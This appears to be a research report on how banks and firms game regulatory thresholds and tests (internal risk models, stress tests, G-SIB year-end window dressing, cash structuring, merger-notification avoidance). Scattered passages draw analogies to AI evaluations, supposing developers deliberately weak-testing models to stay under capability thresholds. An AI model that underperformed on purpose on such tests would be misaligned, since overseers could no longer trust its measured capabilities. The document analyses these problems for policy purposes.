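A quicker method is to have every bank estimate the risk of the same loans. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this with a hypothetical portfolio in 2012 and found differences between banks. The American records of shared loans allow the same comparison with real borrowers, so banks cannot treat the test differently from their actual lending. But a comparison can identify only banks that differ from the rest, so it would not reveal that all of them are too optimistic. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may start reporting what they expect other banks to report, which would make the estimates agree without making them more accurate.

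Supervisors' approval did not prevent the German bias. To get a model approved, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model annually and correct it if the estimates did not fit actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models. Supervisors examined them one at a time, and each had too few defaults to prove a systematic error. Supervisors also couldn't see the interest rates that were inconsistent with the banks' estimates. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site inspections.

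Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too. They do expect the bias to be smaller in that case.

### Why not abolish internal models?

Fixed weights also have a serious fault, because they require too much capital for safe loans and too little for risky ones. Under the standard German rules, an unsecured loan to almost any company required €8 of capital per €100. If banks had put actual default rates into the Basel formula, the safest quarter of the loans in the study would have needed €6.10 and the riskiest quarter €14.30. Since risky borrowers pay higher interest, a bank that wants the best return on its capital will choose the riskiest loans within each category. This was the main criticism of the original Basel rules and the reason for allowing models.

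The German evidence partly supports that defence. Models that supervisors had approved were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. Banks that used them also had a reason to favour safer companies, and did expand their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, but the models underestimated risk most for those same companies.

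### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's compromise is the *output floor*. A bank may still use its models, but the total they produce cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard calculation:

$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = \max(\text{modelled total},\ 0.725 \times \text{standard total})$$

If the standard total is $100, a bank whose models give $60 must count $72.50. At a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs $5.80 of capital instead of $4.80. A bank whose models give $80 is unaffected.

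The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, whatever its motive, without requiring supervisors to prove that the model is wrong. But banks can still understate risk considerably. In the German data, the average weight was 49% for loans under models and 62% for loans under the standard rules. The first is about 80% of the second, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, a 72.5% floor would not have affected the average bank, even though the capital for the unsecured part of its loans was far too low. The floor also applies to a bank's total, so higher estimates elsewhere can offset very low ones for one group of loans.

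A bank at the floor gains nothing from understating its risks further or from measuring them accurately, because its capital now follows the standard calculation. It therefore again has a reason to prefer risky loans within each category. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, based on the Basel Committee's monitoring, reports that the floor would determine the requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

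By October 2025, nearly all the Committee's members had adopted the floor, according to Eurofi (2026), a European forum for banks and regulators. Its status in the three largest Western jurisdictions differs:

- The European Union has applied it since January 2025, starting at 50%. It stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030.
- The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, and KPMG gives 1 January 2030 as the end of the phase-in. Banks may keep their existing models for trading risk until 2028.
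- The United States has no such floor in force. Regulators proposed new rules in March 2026 without a general 72.5% floor, and those rules were still only a proposal in July, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The proposal had no deadline for implementation either, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

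Some in Europe want to weaken the floor. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the American proposal is not a precedent for doing so, because it would remove most internal models for credit risk and keep them mainly for trading. That would leave far fewer models for a floor to restrain.

CEPS also argues that the floor adds little to the capital that European banks need overall, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have limited their capacity to lend. In the German study, however, banks that adopted models, and so needed less capital, increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks after 2007. Part of that growth displaced lending by smaller banks, so it doesn't establish that companies as a whole would borrow less under a stricter floor.

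## How do banks respond to stress tests and size scores?

In a supervisory *stress test*, the regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and sets the bank's capital requirement accordingly. A bank with little influence over the regulator's model still controls the balance sheet that goes into it. Regulators also score the largest banks on how much damage their failure could do, and a higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. Banks have tried to influence both results, and managing the score is the closest parallel in banking to staying just below a threshold.

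### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The American tests began in 2009, during the financial crisis. According to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), the US central bank, the scenario had to include a further severe fall in house prices to rebuild confidence in the banks. Regulators used models to estimate loss rates for different kinds of loan under the scenario, then calculated how much capital each bank needed to absorb the losses and keep lending.

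The test has since become annual. The 2026 scenario put 32 banks through a global recession in which US unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by roughly 30% and commercial property prices by about 39%, according to Particle's *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*. The result normally determines a bank's *stress capital buffer*, an amount of capital it must hold on top of the basic minimum:

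$$\text{buffer} = \max(2.5\%,\ \text{starting ratio} - \text{lowest projected ratio} + \text{dividends})$$

Both ratios are capital ratios, and the last term is a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the imaginary recession and plans dividends of 0.6% needs a buffer of 3.6%. Raising the low point to 9.2% cuts the buffer to 3.4%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that difference frees $2 billion of capital. The buffer has no notch, so every small improvement lowers it until it reaches the 2.5% minimum.

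### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Before the crisis, the United States had tied capital requirements to a stress test only once, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, had published the test in full. The test showed both companies to be sound, but in September 2008 the government had to take control of them.

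In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examined how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, a key part of the model. They found that the regulator never changed the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. In the abstract, they call the experience "a spectacular failure".

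A stress test that assumes a mild fall in house prices can miss most of the risk, because losses do not rise in proportion to the fall in prices. Suppose a borrower owes $80,000 on a $100,000 house. After a 15% fall the house is worth $85,000, and a borrower who can't pay can still sell it and clear the debt. After a 30% fall it is worth $70,000, and the lender would lose at least $10,000 if the borrower defaulted. A test that stops at 15% would show no loss on this loan. An old model understates the risk further if lenders have since begun making riskier loans that it treats like the earlier ones.

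Frame and his colleagues blame the regulator's model and scenario. Their explanation doesn't require the companies to have gamed anything, so the case provides little evidence about how much gaming disclosure causes. It does show that publishing a test is not enough to keep it accurate, since outsiders could inspect this one for years and the regulator still didn't update it. In an earlier version, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) noted that the test was complex and "fully disclosed". Publication may even have slowed improvements, because a regulator that writes its model into a formal rule has to change the rule to change the model.

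### Safer lending or better results?

In *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that banks subject to the modern tests reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. A bank with fewer risky loans should also lose less in a real recession, so this response is not gaming. It could still be bad for the economy if some of those borrowers had worthwhile uses for the money.

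To game a stress test, a bank would move into assets that the regulator's model treats as safer than they are. Suppose a bank thinks two kinds of loan would lose 6% and 10% in a severe recession, but the regulator's model projects 6% for both. As under fixed risk weights, the riskier loans pay more interest but need no more capital. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, its own estimate of the loss rises by $400 million, while the official projection stays the same.

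To do this deliberately, the bank has to know where the model is wrong. Secrecy makes that harder, but it may not make results very hard to guess. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. This is partly because a large bank's loans don't change much in a year. A bank that can forecast its result from last year's is less uncertain, and so has less reason to be cautious, than the model's secrecy would suggest. But knowing the total is less useful for gaming the test than knowing how the model treats each kind of loan.

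### Should the regulator reveal its model?

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms. From 2019 it gave more information on certain equations and key variables and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains.

One argument for disclosing stress test models is that outsiders can't otherwise verify how well they perform. Kupiec makes this complaint in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at considerable cost. Banks also want disclosure so they can plan. A bank that can't tell how much capital a new line of lending will require may avoid lending that the regulator would have welcomed.

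Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built a theory around this last problem. In their model, revealing the test leads to gaming, but secrecy can make banks invest too little in socially useful assets for fear of failing. An invented example shows why. Suppose a bank would gain $10 million from an asset that passes the test and lose $40 million on one that fails, because it would have to raise capital in a hurry. If $q$ is the chance of passing, the bank invests only when

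$$10q > 40(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 80%. With a 70% chance, the bank stays away, although the regulator would have approved the asset more often than not.

Publishing the model solves that problem, because the bank then knows which assets will pass and can invest in them. But it will also invest in dangerous assets that the model passes by mistake. The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If 85% of such assets passed, the bank would invest again, but more assets that ought to fail would also pass.

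Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be the best policy even when an easier test is available, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are not very costly. Partial disclosure is therefore often best. Their theory doesn't determine how much the Federal Reserve should reveal, because that depends on how much banks game the test and how much useful lending they avoid, both of which are hard to observe. Developers of undisclosed AI test tasks face a related choice about how much to reveal.

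### The Federal Reserve opens its models

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise its stress tests. Groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on a Chinese financial news site. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 24 October 2025 to seek comment on publishing the models for the first time. The documents were to include equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, supported the change but regretted that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

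Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the published models by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimated, making their balance sheets look better for the test, and briefly buying *hedges* (positions that offset losses) that they could not realistically keep in a crisis. If every bank favoured the same assets, the tests might also create a new concentration of risk.

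Barr expected the public comments to lower capital requirements as well, through what he called a "one-way ratchet". Banks would object to the parts of a model that overstated their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understated them. Suppose a model has five errors that each raise projected losses by $1 billion and five that each lower them by $1 billion, so the total is right. If banks persuade the regulator to correct only the errors that raise losses, every correction is justified but the total ends up $5 billion too low.

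He also thought a model that needed a long public review before each change would fall behind as banks invented new products, which happened to the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test. He pointed out that disclosure is hard to reverse, because a regulator that regrets it can't make the banks forget the models.

Barr noted that the proposal acknowledged there would be more gaming but did not try to estimate how much. His most concrete figure concerns a separate change, to the models for credit, market and operational risk. He calculated that in the 2024 or 2025 test the new versions would have left projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher, a difference of roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relied on the industry's own estimates and so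 gave banks a reason to make them more optimistic.

In February 2026 the board kept each bank's existing buffer until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Barr dissented again because he wanted buffers to reflect the banks' latest risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). In that June's test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than at any time since a 2020 reform (Kyle Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). Banks may have become safer or better at the test, but the result could also reflect the scenario, whose severity Barr had put at the low end of past tests.

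The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. Kyle Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Federal Reserve will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The Chinese report adds that the Fed will consult only on significant model changes, and that averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has been able to comment on. The Fed expects the reforms to leave overall capital requirements much the same, while Barr still expects them to weaken both the tests and the banks.

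Averaging over two years will make requirements steadier. If $x_t$ is the result in year $t$, the averaged requirement changes from one year to the next by

$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}$$

Averaging results over two years halves the typical change if results vary independently from year to year. This matches the Federal Reserve's estimate of about 50% for the reforms. But averaging does little to discourage gaming. A bank that lowers one result by 0.4 percentage points would lower its average by 0.2 points in each of two years, instead of getting the full 0.4-point reduction in one. If it does this every year, it gets the full reduction every year.

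Another part of the final rules may do more. The Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market shocks and count the larger loss. A hedge that pays off if interest rates rise, for example, could add to losses in a shock where they fall. To protect its result, a bank would have to reduce its losses in both shocks.

### Scores for the largest banks

The failure of a very large bank can harm the whole financial system, so the Basel Committee and national regulators require *global systemically important banks*, or G-SIBs, to hold extra capital. The Committee's method covers five aspects of a bank: its size, its links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. Each aspect has one or more indicators, and for each indicator a bank gets points according to its share of the total for all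 the banks in the assessment:

$$\text{indicator score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{bank's amount}}{\text{total for all banks}}$$

A weighted average of these gives the bank's overall score, which determines its band. Banks scoring from 330 to 429 need extra capital of 2% of risk-weighted assets, and those scoring from 430 to 529 need 2.5%. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that in the 2025 assessment, Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a band while Deutsche Bank moved down one. These changes show that the thresholds matter in practice, but not that any bank manipulated its score.

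A hypothetical bank with a score of 432 and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need $5 billion less capital if its score fell by three points, while a bank with a score of 480 would get no reduction from losing 40. Under the Committee's method, the score has depended mostly on figures from the last day of the year. A bank just above a threshold can therefore shrink briefly in late December and grow again in January, which regulators call *window dressing*.

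### What shrinks in December

In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Federal Reserve, 2020), Berry, Khan and Rezende examined the American G-SIBs, whose capital surcharges depend on their fourth-quarter scores. They reported the average changes in that quarter.

| Indicator | Change in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|
| Derivatives traded privately between two parties | −13.4% |
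| Shares and bonds underwritten for customers | −5.8% |
| Claims across borders | −3.5% |
| Payments | −2.9% |
| Assets held with other financial firms | −2.2% |
| Total exposures | −0.8% |
| Assets that are hardest to value | +3.3% |
| Liabilities to other financial firms | +4.0% |

Of these changes, only the fall in derivatives was statistically significant. The banks as a whole hardly shrank, so they seem to have concentrated on an indicator they could change cheaply. If derivatives contributed 21 of the hypothetical bank's 432 points, a 13.4% cut would remove 2.8 points and lower its score to 429.2, just below the threshold.

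Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021), in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?*, trace most of the fall to interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed for variable interest on an agreed sum. The indicator counts this sum, called the *notional amount*, although it never changes hands. A bank with two $100 million swaps that nearly cancel each other out has very little exposure, but they add $200 million to the indicator. Ending both removes the $200 million and leaves the bank's risk almost unchanged. Ending them may also make the bank slightly simpler to wind up if it fails, but that benefit disappears if the bank enters new swaps in January.

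Berry and colleagues found that the December drop in derivatives was larger at the G-SIBs than at other banks, and that it grew after the surcharges began. A seasonal decline unrelated to capital would not by itself explain these differences, so the surcharge is a likely cause, though large dealers could have become more seasonal at the same time for some other reason.

### Which banks do it most

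European banks show a similar pattern across more of their business. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) found in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that G-SIBs in the European Union shrank their balance sheets at the end of the year by enough to reduce their surcharges or escape the G-SIB category. The banks particularly cut their assets and liabilities with other financial firms. According to a summary on the financial news site Mondo Visione, G-SIBs with stronger capital ratios or higher national surcharges did less window dressing.

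Some banks face national surcharges that already require more capital than their international score would, so lowering the score may save them nothing. These banks shrink less at the end of the year, which is useful evidence that other banks shrink to lower their scores. Seasonal business alone would not explain the difference, because both groups have the same holidays and tax deadlines. The link between capital ratios and year-end shrinking resembles the results for internal models, where banks with less capital also reported lower risk.

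Markus Behn, who also worked on the German loan study, reached similar conclusions with different co-authors in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022). Banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, especially banks that had more to gain from a lower score or whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. As a result, scores may understate banks' importance and rank them in the wrong order. Companies and investors can also suffer when a bank withdraws from a market for a few weeks, because they rely on its services.

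The ranking problem arises because scores are relative. Naylor et al. (2024) point out that window dressing by a few banks can change the requirements of all of them. For example, if ten banks have equal amounts of some activity, each scores 1,000 points on it. If nine of them cut the activity by 13.4% in December, the tenth bank's score rises to 1,137. If all ten make the cut, each still scores 1,000, but any bank that then stops cutting will get a higher score. This pressure applies less to American banks because their surcharge often depends on a second score, which uses fixed coefficients instead of shares of a total.

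Banks dispute how much of the December decline regulators should count as manipulation. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that companies in many industries tidy up their accounts and renegotiate contracts at the end of the year. That is a fair objection to blaming window dressing for the whole decline, but the Basel Committee's research attributes only about half of it to the practice, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Seasonal business can't easily explain why the effect is larger where banks gain more from a lower score, so the Forum's argument supports lowering the estimate of window dressing, but not to zero.

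### Averaging over the year

Regulators don't have to determine why banks shrink at year-end if they stop basing scores on a single day's figures. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, note that ordinary seasonal swings also distort year-end figures. Averaging over the year reduces the distortion from both deliberate year-end cuts and seasonal swings. A bank can lower its average substantially only by staying smaller for much of the year, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

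How well this works depends on how many days are averaged. Suppose a bank cuts its derivatives by 13.4% for five trading days at a time, in a year with 250 trading days. The official figure would fall as follows.

| Official figure | Cut at year-end only | Cut at every month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the last day of the year | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Average of 12 month-end values | 1.1% | 13.4% |
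| Average of all daily values | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Averaging month-end values limits what a bank can gain by shrinking once a year, but the bank could still shrink at the end of every month. Even so, monthly averaging should discourage this, because repeated cuts would cost the bank more and customers would notice. Daily averaging leaves much less to gain, but it requires banks to produce reliable figures every day. For derivatives, SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a letter from several trade associations, asks the Federal Reserve to use values no more frequent than monthly.

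Averaging suits banks because their activities rise and fall, and the regulator cares about their size over the whole year. An AI model's abilities don't temporarily shrink in this way, and if its developer uses weak prompts in every test, the average will be as misleading as any single result. Testing at more points in training and counting the highest score would be a closer equivalent for AI models.

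### Where the rules stand

The Basel Committee has described window dressing as regulatory arbitrage that defeats the purpose of its standards and may disrupt markets, according to A-Team Insight. In 2024 it consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages (Retail Banker International, *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*). The committee does not appear to have adopted a final standard since.

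American regulators proposed in March 2026 that banks calculate certain indicators as annual averages of daily or monthly values instead of taking them from a single date, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks*. The bands would also become narrower, with the surcharge rising in steps of 0.1 percentage points. For the hypothetical bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, dropping below one threshold would reduce required capital by $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

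The same proposal would lower surcharges in general. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports a projected fall in the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, due to smaller coefficients, automatic adjustment for economic growth and other changes. Banks could therefore lose most of the benefit of window dressing and still need less capital than before. Barr supported many parts of the wider package but voted against it because of its combined effect on capital (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, 2026).

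EconoTimes reported on 1 December, in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), that Bowman had told Congress the surcharge rule was nearly ready. Gayed writes in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) that the board is due to vote on the final version on 10 December 2026.

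## How do laws stop people splitting or timing activity to stay under a line?

Averaging a bank's figures over the year makes it less profitable for the bank to shrink them in December, but doesn't forbid it. Legislators have sometimes banned this kind of avoidance outright. The clearest example is the American law against splitting up cash transactions so that a bank won't report them.

### Cash just under $10,000

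American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. These reports help investigators trace criminal money and hidden income. A customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, which lawyers call *structuring*.

The duty to report falls on the bank, so a customer who divided a deposit had not obviously broken any law. Several appeal courts held that such schemes were not a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern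 of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

A person can commit this offence with legally obtained money. This helps prosecutors, who don't have to trace the cash to a drug sale, but it also exposes people who have committed no other offence to prosecution.

### Ratzlaf and Congress's reply

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without a report. A casino employee took him to local banks, which had the same duty to report, so he bought a series of checks for $9,500 each.

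Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to avoid it. But he argued that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because the criminal penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four and reversed his conviction.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. In 1873 the Court had similarly described it as lawful to avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two $10 checks.

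Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the existing test already protected the innocent, because anyone who sets out to defeat a bank's reporting duty must know that the law regulates large cash transactions. He predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer the extra knowledge the ruling required from a defendant's conduct.

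Blackmun's prediction was closer to what happened in the following months. Investigators had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the structuring law, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress removed "willfully" from the structuring offence in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade the report.

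Lawmakers would face the same choice about what must be proved if they banned deliberately weak AI tests. Requiring proof that the developer knew the law would matter less than it did for Ratzlaf, since a large company has lawyers. Proving that the developer wanted a low score would be much harder than proving Ratzlaf's intent, because few developers would admit their intent as he did.

### Adding transactions together

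Authorities don't have to prove a motive if the total alone triggers the duty. Under the *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its domestic branches count as one bank. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

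It can be hard to say what an institution knows. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, concerns a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both.

Aggregation also stops at the end of the day. Someone who deposits $9,900 on each of five days pays in $49,500 without triggering a cash report. The ban on structuring covers this case because it applies to any amount of cash, at any number of banks, on any number of days. Banks must also file a *suspicious activity report*, which can name the customer as a suspect, on transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the customer is evading the cash report.

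Deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report, as FinCEN and four other regulators confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The bank needs some reason to think the customer chose the amounts to evade the rule.

### Innocent people who fit the pattern

Deposits just under $10,000 are weak evidence of structuring. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cash businesses structure their deposits, all in sums just under $10,000. If 2% of the honest businesses deposit similar sums, perhaps because their insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, then 100 structuring businesses and 198 honest ones fit the same pattern. About two-thirds of the businesses that fit it are innocent.

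For years the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money based mainly on such patterns, using civil forfeiture, which requires no criminal conviction. Investigators need probable cause to seize the money, and to keep it the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. According to IRS data obtained by the Institute for Justice, a group that campaigns against civil forfeiture, the agency seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 structuring cases from 2005 to 2012. In at least a third of those cases, it alleged only a series of cash transactions under $10,000.

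*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reviewed a random sample of seizures from 2012 to 2014. The money came from a legal source in 252 of the 278 investigations where the report could identify the source. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

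Owners whose money came from a legal source may still have been structuring, and TIGTA considered the pattern of transactions compelling in many cases. But investigators usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanations. Only one of the 252 cases reached a judgment, and the owner won that case because the government had missed a deadline.

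The enforcers also had a financial incentive, because agencies that helped with an investigation could request up to 80% of the forfeited money. By September 2015, the Treasury had approved sharing with them 44% of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures in 2012 to 2015.

The people affected included an Iowa restaurant owner who lost $33,000 and a North Carolina shopkeeper who lost $107,000, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*. After bad publicity, the IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in the financial year ending just before the announcement to 22 in the next.

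Fort told Congress (*Written Testimony of John D. Fort*, 2018) that the IRS had received 464 petitions for the return of forfeited money. It granted 174 of the 208 it could decide itself, returning about $9.9 million, and recommended relief in 194 others. Since July 2019, the U.S. Code has allowed the IRS to seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime, although structuring legal money is still an offence.

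A developer whose model scores 59 against a threshold of 60 is in a similar position to a shopkeeper who deposits $9,900. The score is a reason to ask for the test records, but a regulator that penalised every score just under the threshold would also punish honest developers.

### Changing the line

GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent sum in 2023 was about $72,880, so the rule now covers far more ordinary business than it once did. The number of reports has risen by about 62% since 2002.

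In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties urged FinCEN to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

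The Treasury can also lower the reporting line for particular places. Certain money-service businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). To issue such an order, the Treasury needs reasonable grounds to think extra reports are necessary for the law's purposes or to prevent evasion, but it doesn't have to show that any particular customer structured a transaction. The order makes it harder to avoid a report by staying just under $10,000, but it creates a new line at $1,000.

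### Mergers that regulators don't hear about

American companies once merged with rivals quietly, hoping that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time regulators noticed. Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify regulators before they complete a large deal. The main threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. Regulators may also challenge mergers below the threshold, but they have to learn about them some other way.

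Unlike the cash threshold, the merger-notification threshold now rises almost every year. The largest change took effect in 2001, when Congress raised it from $15 million to $50 million, as *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* recounts. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the newly exempt deals. Investigations of them fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny, which they could do without disguising their deals because the higher threshold already exempted them.

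More mergers between competitors don't necessarily reduce competition, since some mainly cut costs. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann had not shown harm to competition. Wollmann's research on kidney dialysis clinics provides some of that evidence. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Patients can't easily travel far for dialysis, so the benefit may be smaller in industries with wider markets.

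Other companies seem to adjust their deals to fit under the line. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the thresholds. An earlier summary of the paper describes contract terms that leave room to value the deal lower, such as payments that depend on later results and jobs for the target's managers. Suppose a buyer would pay $140 million for a company. It could pay $125 million at once and promise up to $15 million more if sales reach a target. The deal stays below the 2026 threshold if the parties can justify valuing that promise at $8.9 million or less.

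After these deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose for both the buyers and their competitors. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt its competitors, so the competitors' gains suggest that competition weakened.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of drug companies, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they examined, the buyer wanted to stop a drug project from competing with its own products. These purchases were disproportionately common just below the notification threshold. Such buyers have the most to fear from a review, so chance or ordinary bargaining is a less likely explanation for the clustering.

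Under a rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for reviewing mergers, regulators apply the law to the substance of a deal and disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification. A buyer that split one purchase into two contracts for this reason would have to notify regulators as if it had signed one. The surplus of deals below the line suggests that the rule has not stopped avoidance. One likely reason is that a payment tied to future sales often has a genuine business purpose, so regulators would struggle to prove that the companies included it to avoid a review.

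Proving avoidance more often would not stop every harmful deal, because some are small without any manipulation, and anti-avoidance rules do not apply to them. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied unreported mergers with listed targets, where manipulation of the deal's size is unlikely. These mergers also led to less research spending, less patenting and weaker competition than reported ones.

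Regulators can reach deals below the notification thresholds only if their powers cover such deals. The FTC has ordered large technology companies to disclose acquisitions they had not been required to report, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023). Italy's competition authority has a *call-in power* that lets it demand notification of a merger below the usual thresholds for up to six months after completion. It can do so if the companies are large enough and the deal poses a concrete risk to competition.

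### What the authority has to prove

Merger law also treats a parent and all the companies it controls as one buyer, which stops a company from using a subsidiary to stay under the line.

| Tool | Example | What the authority must show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Cash paid in on one day | The same person was behind the transactions, and the bank knew | Deposits spread over several days |
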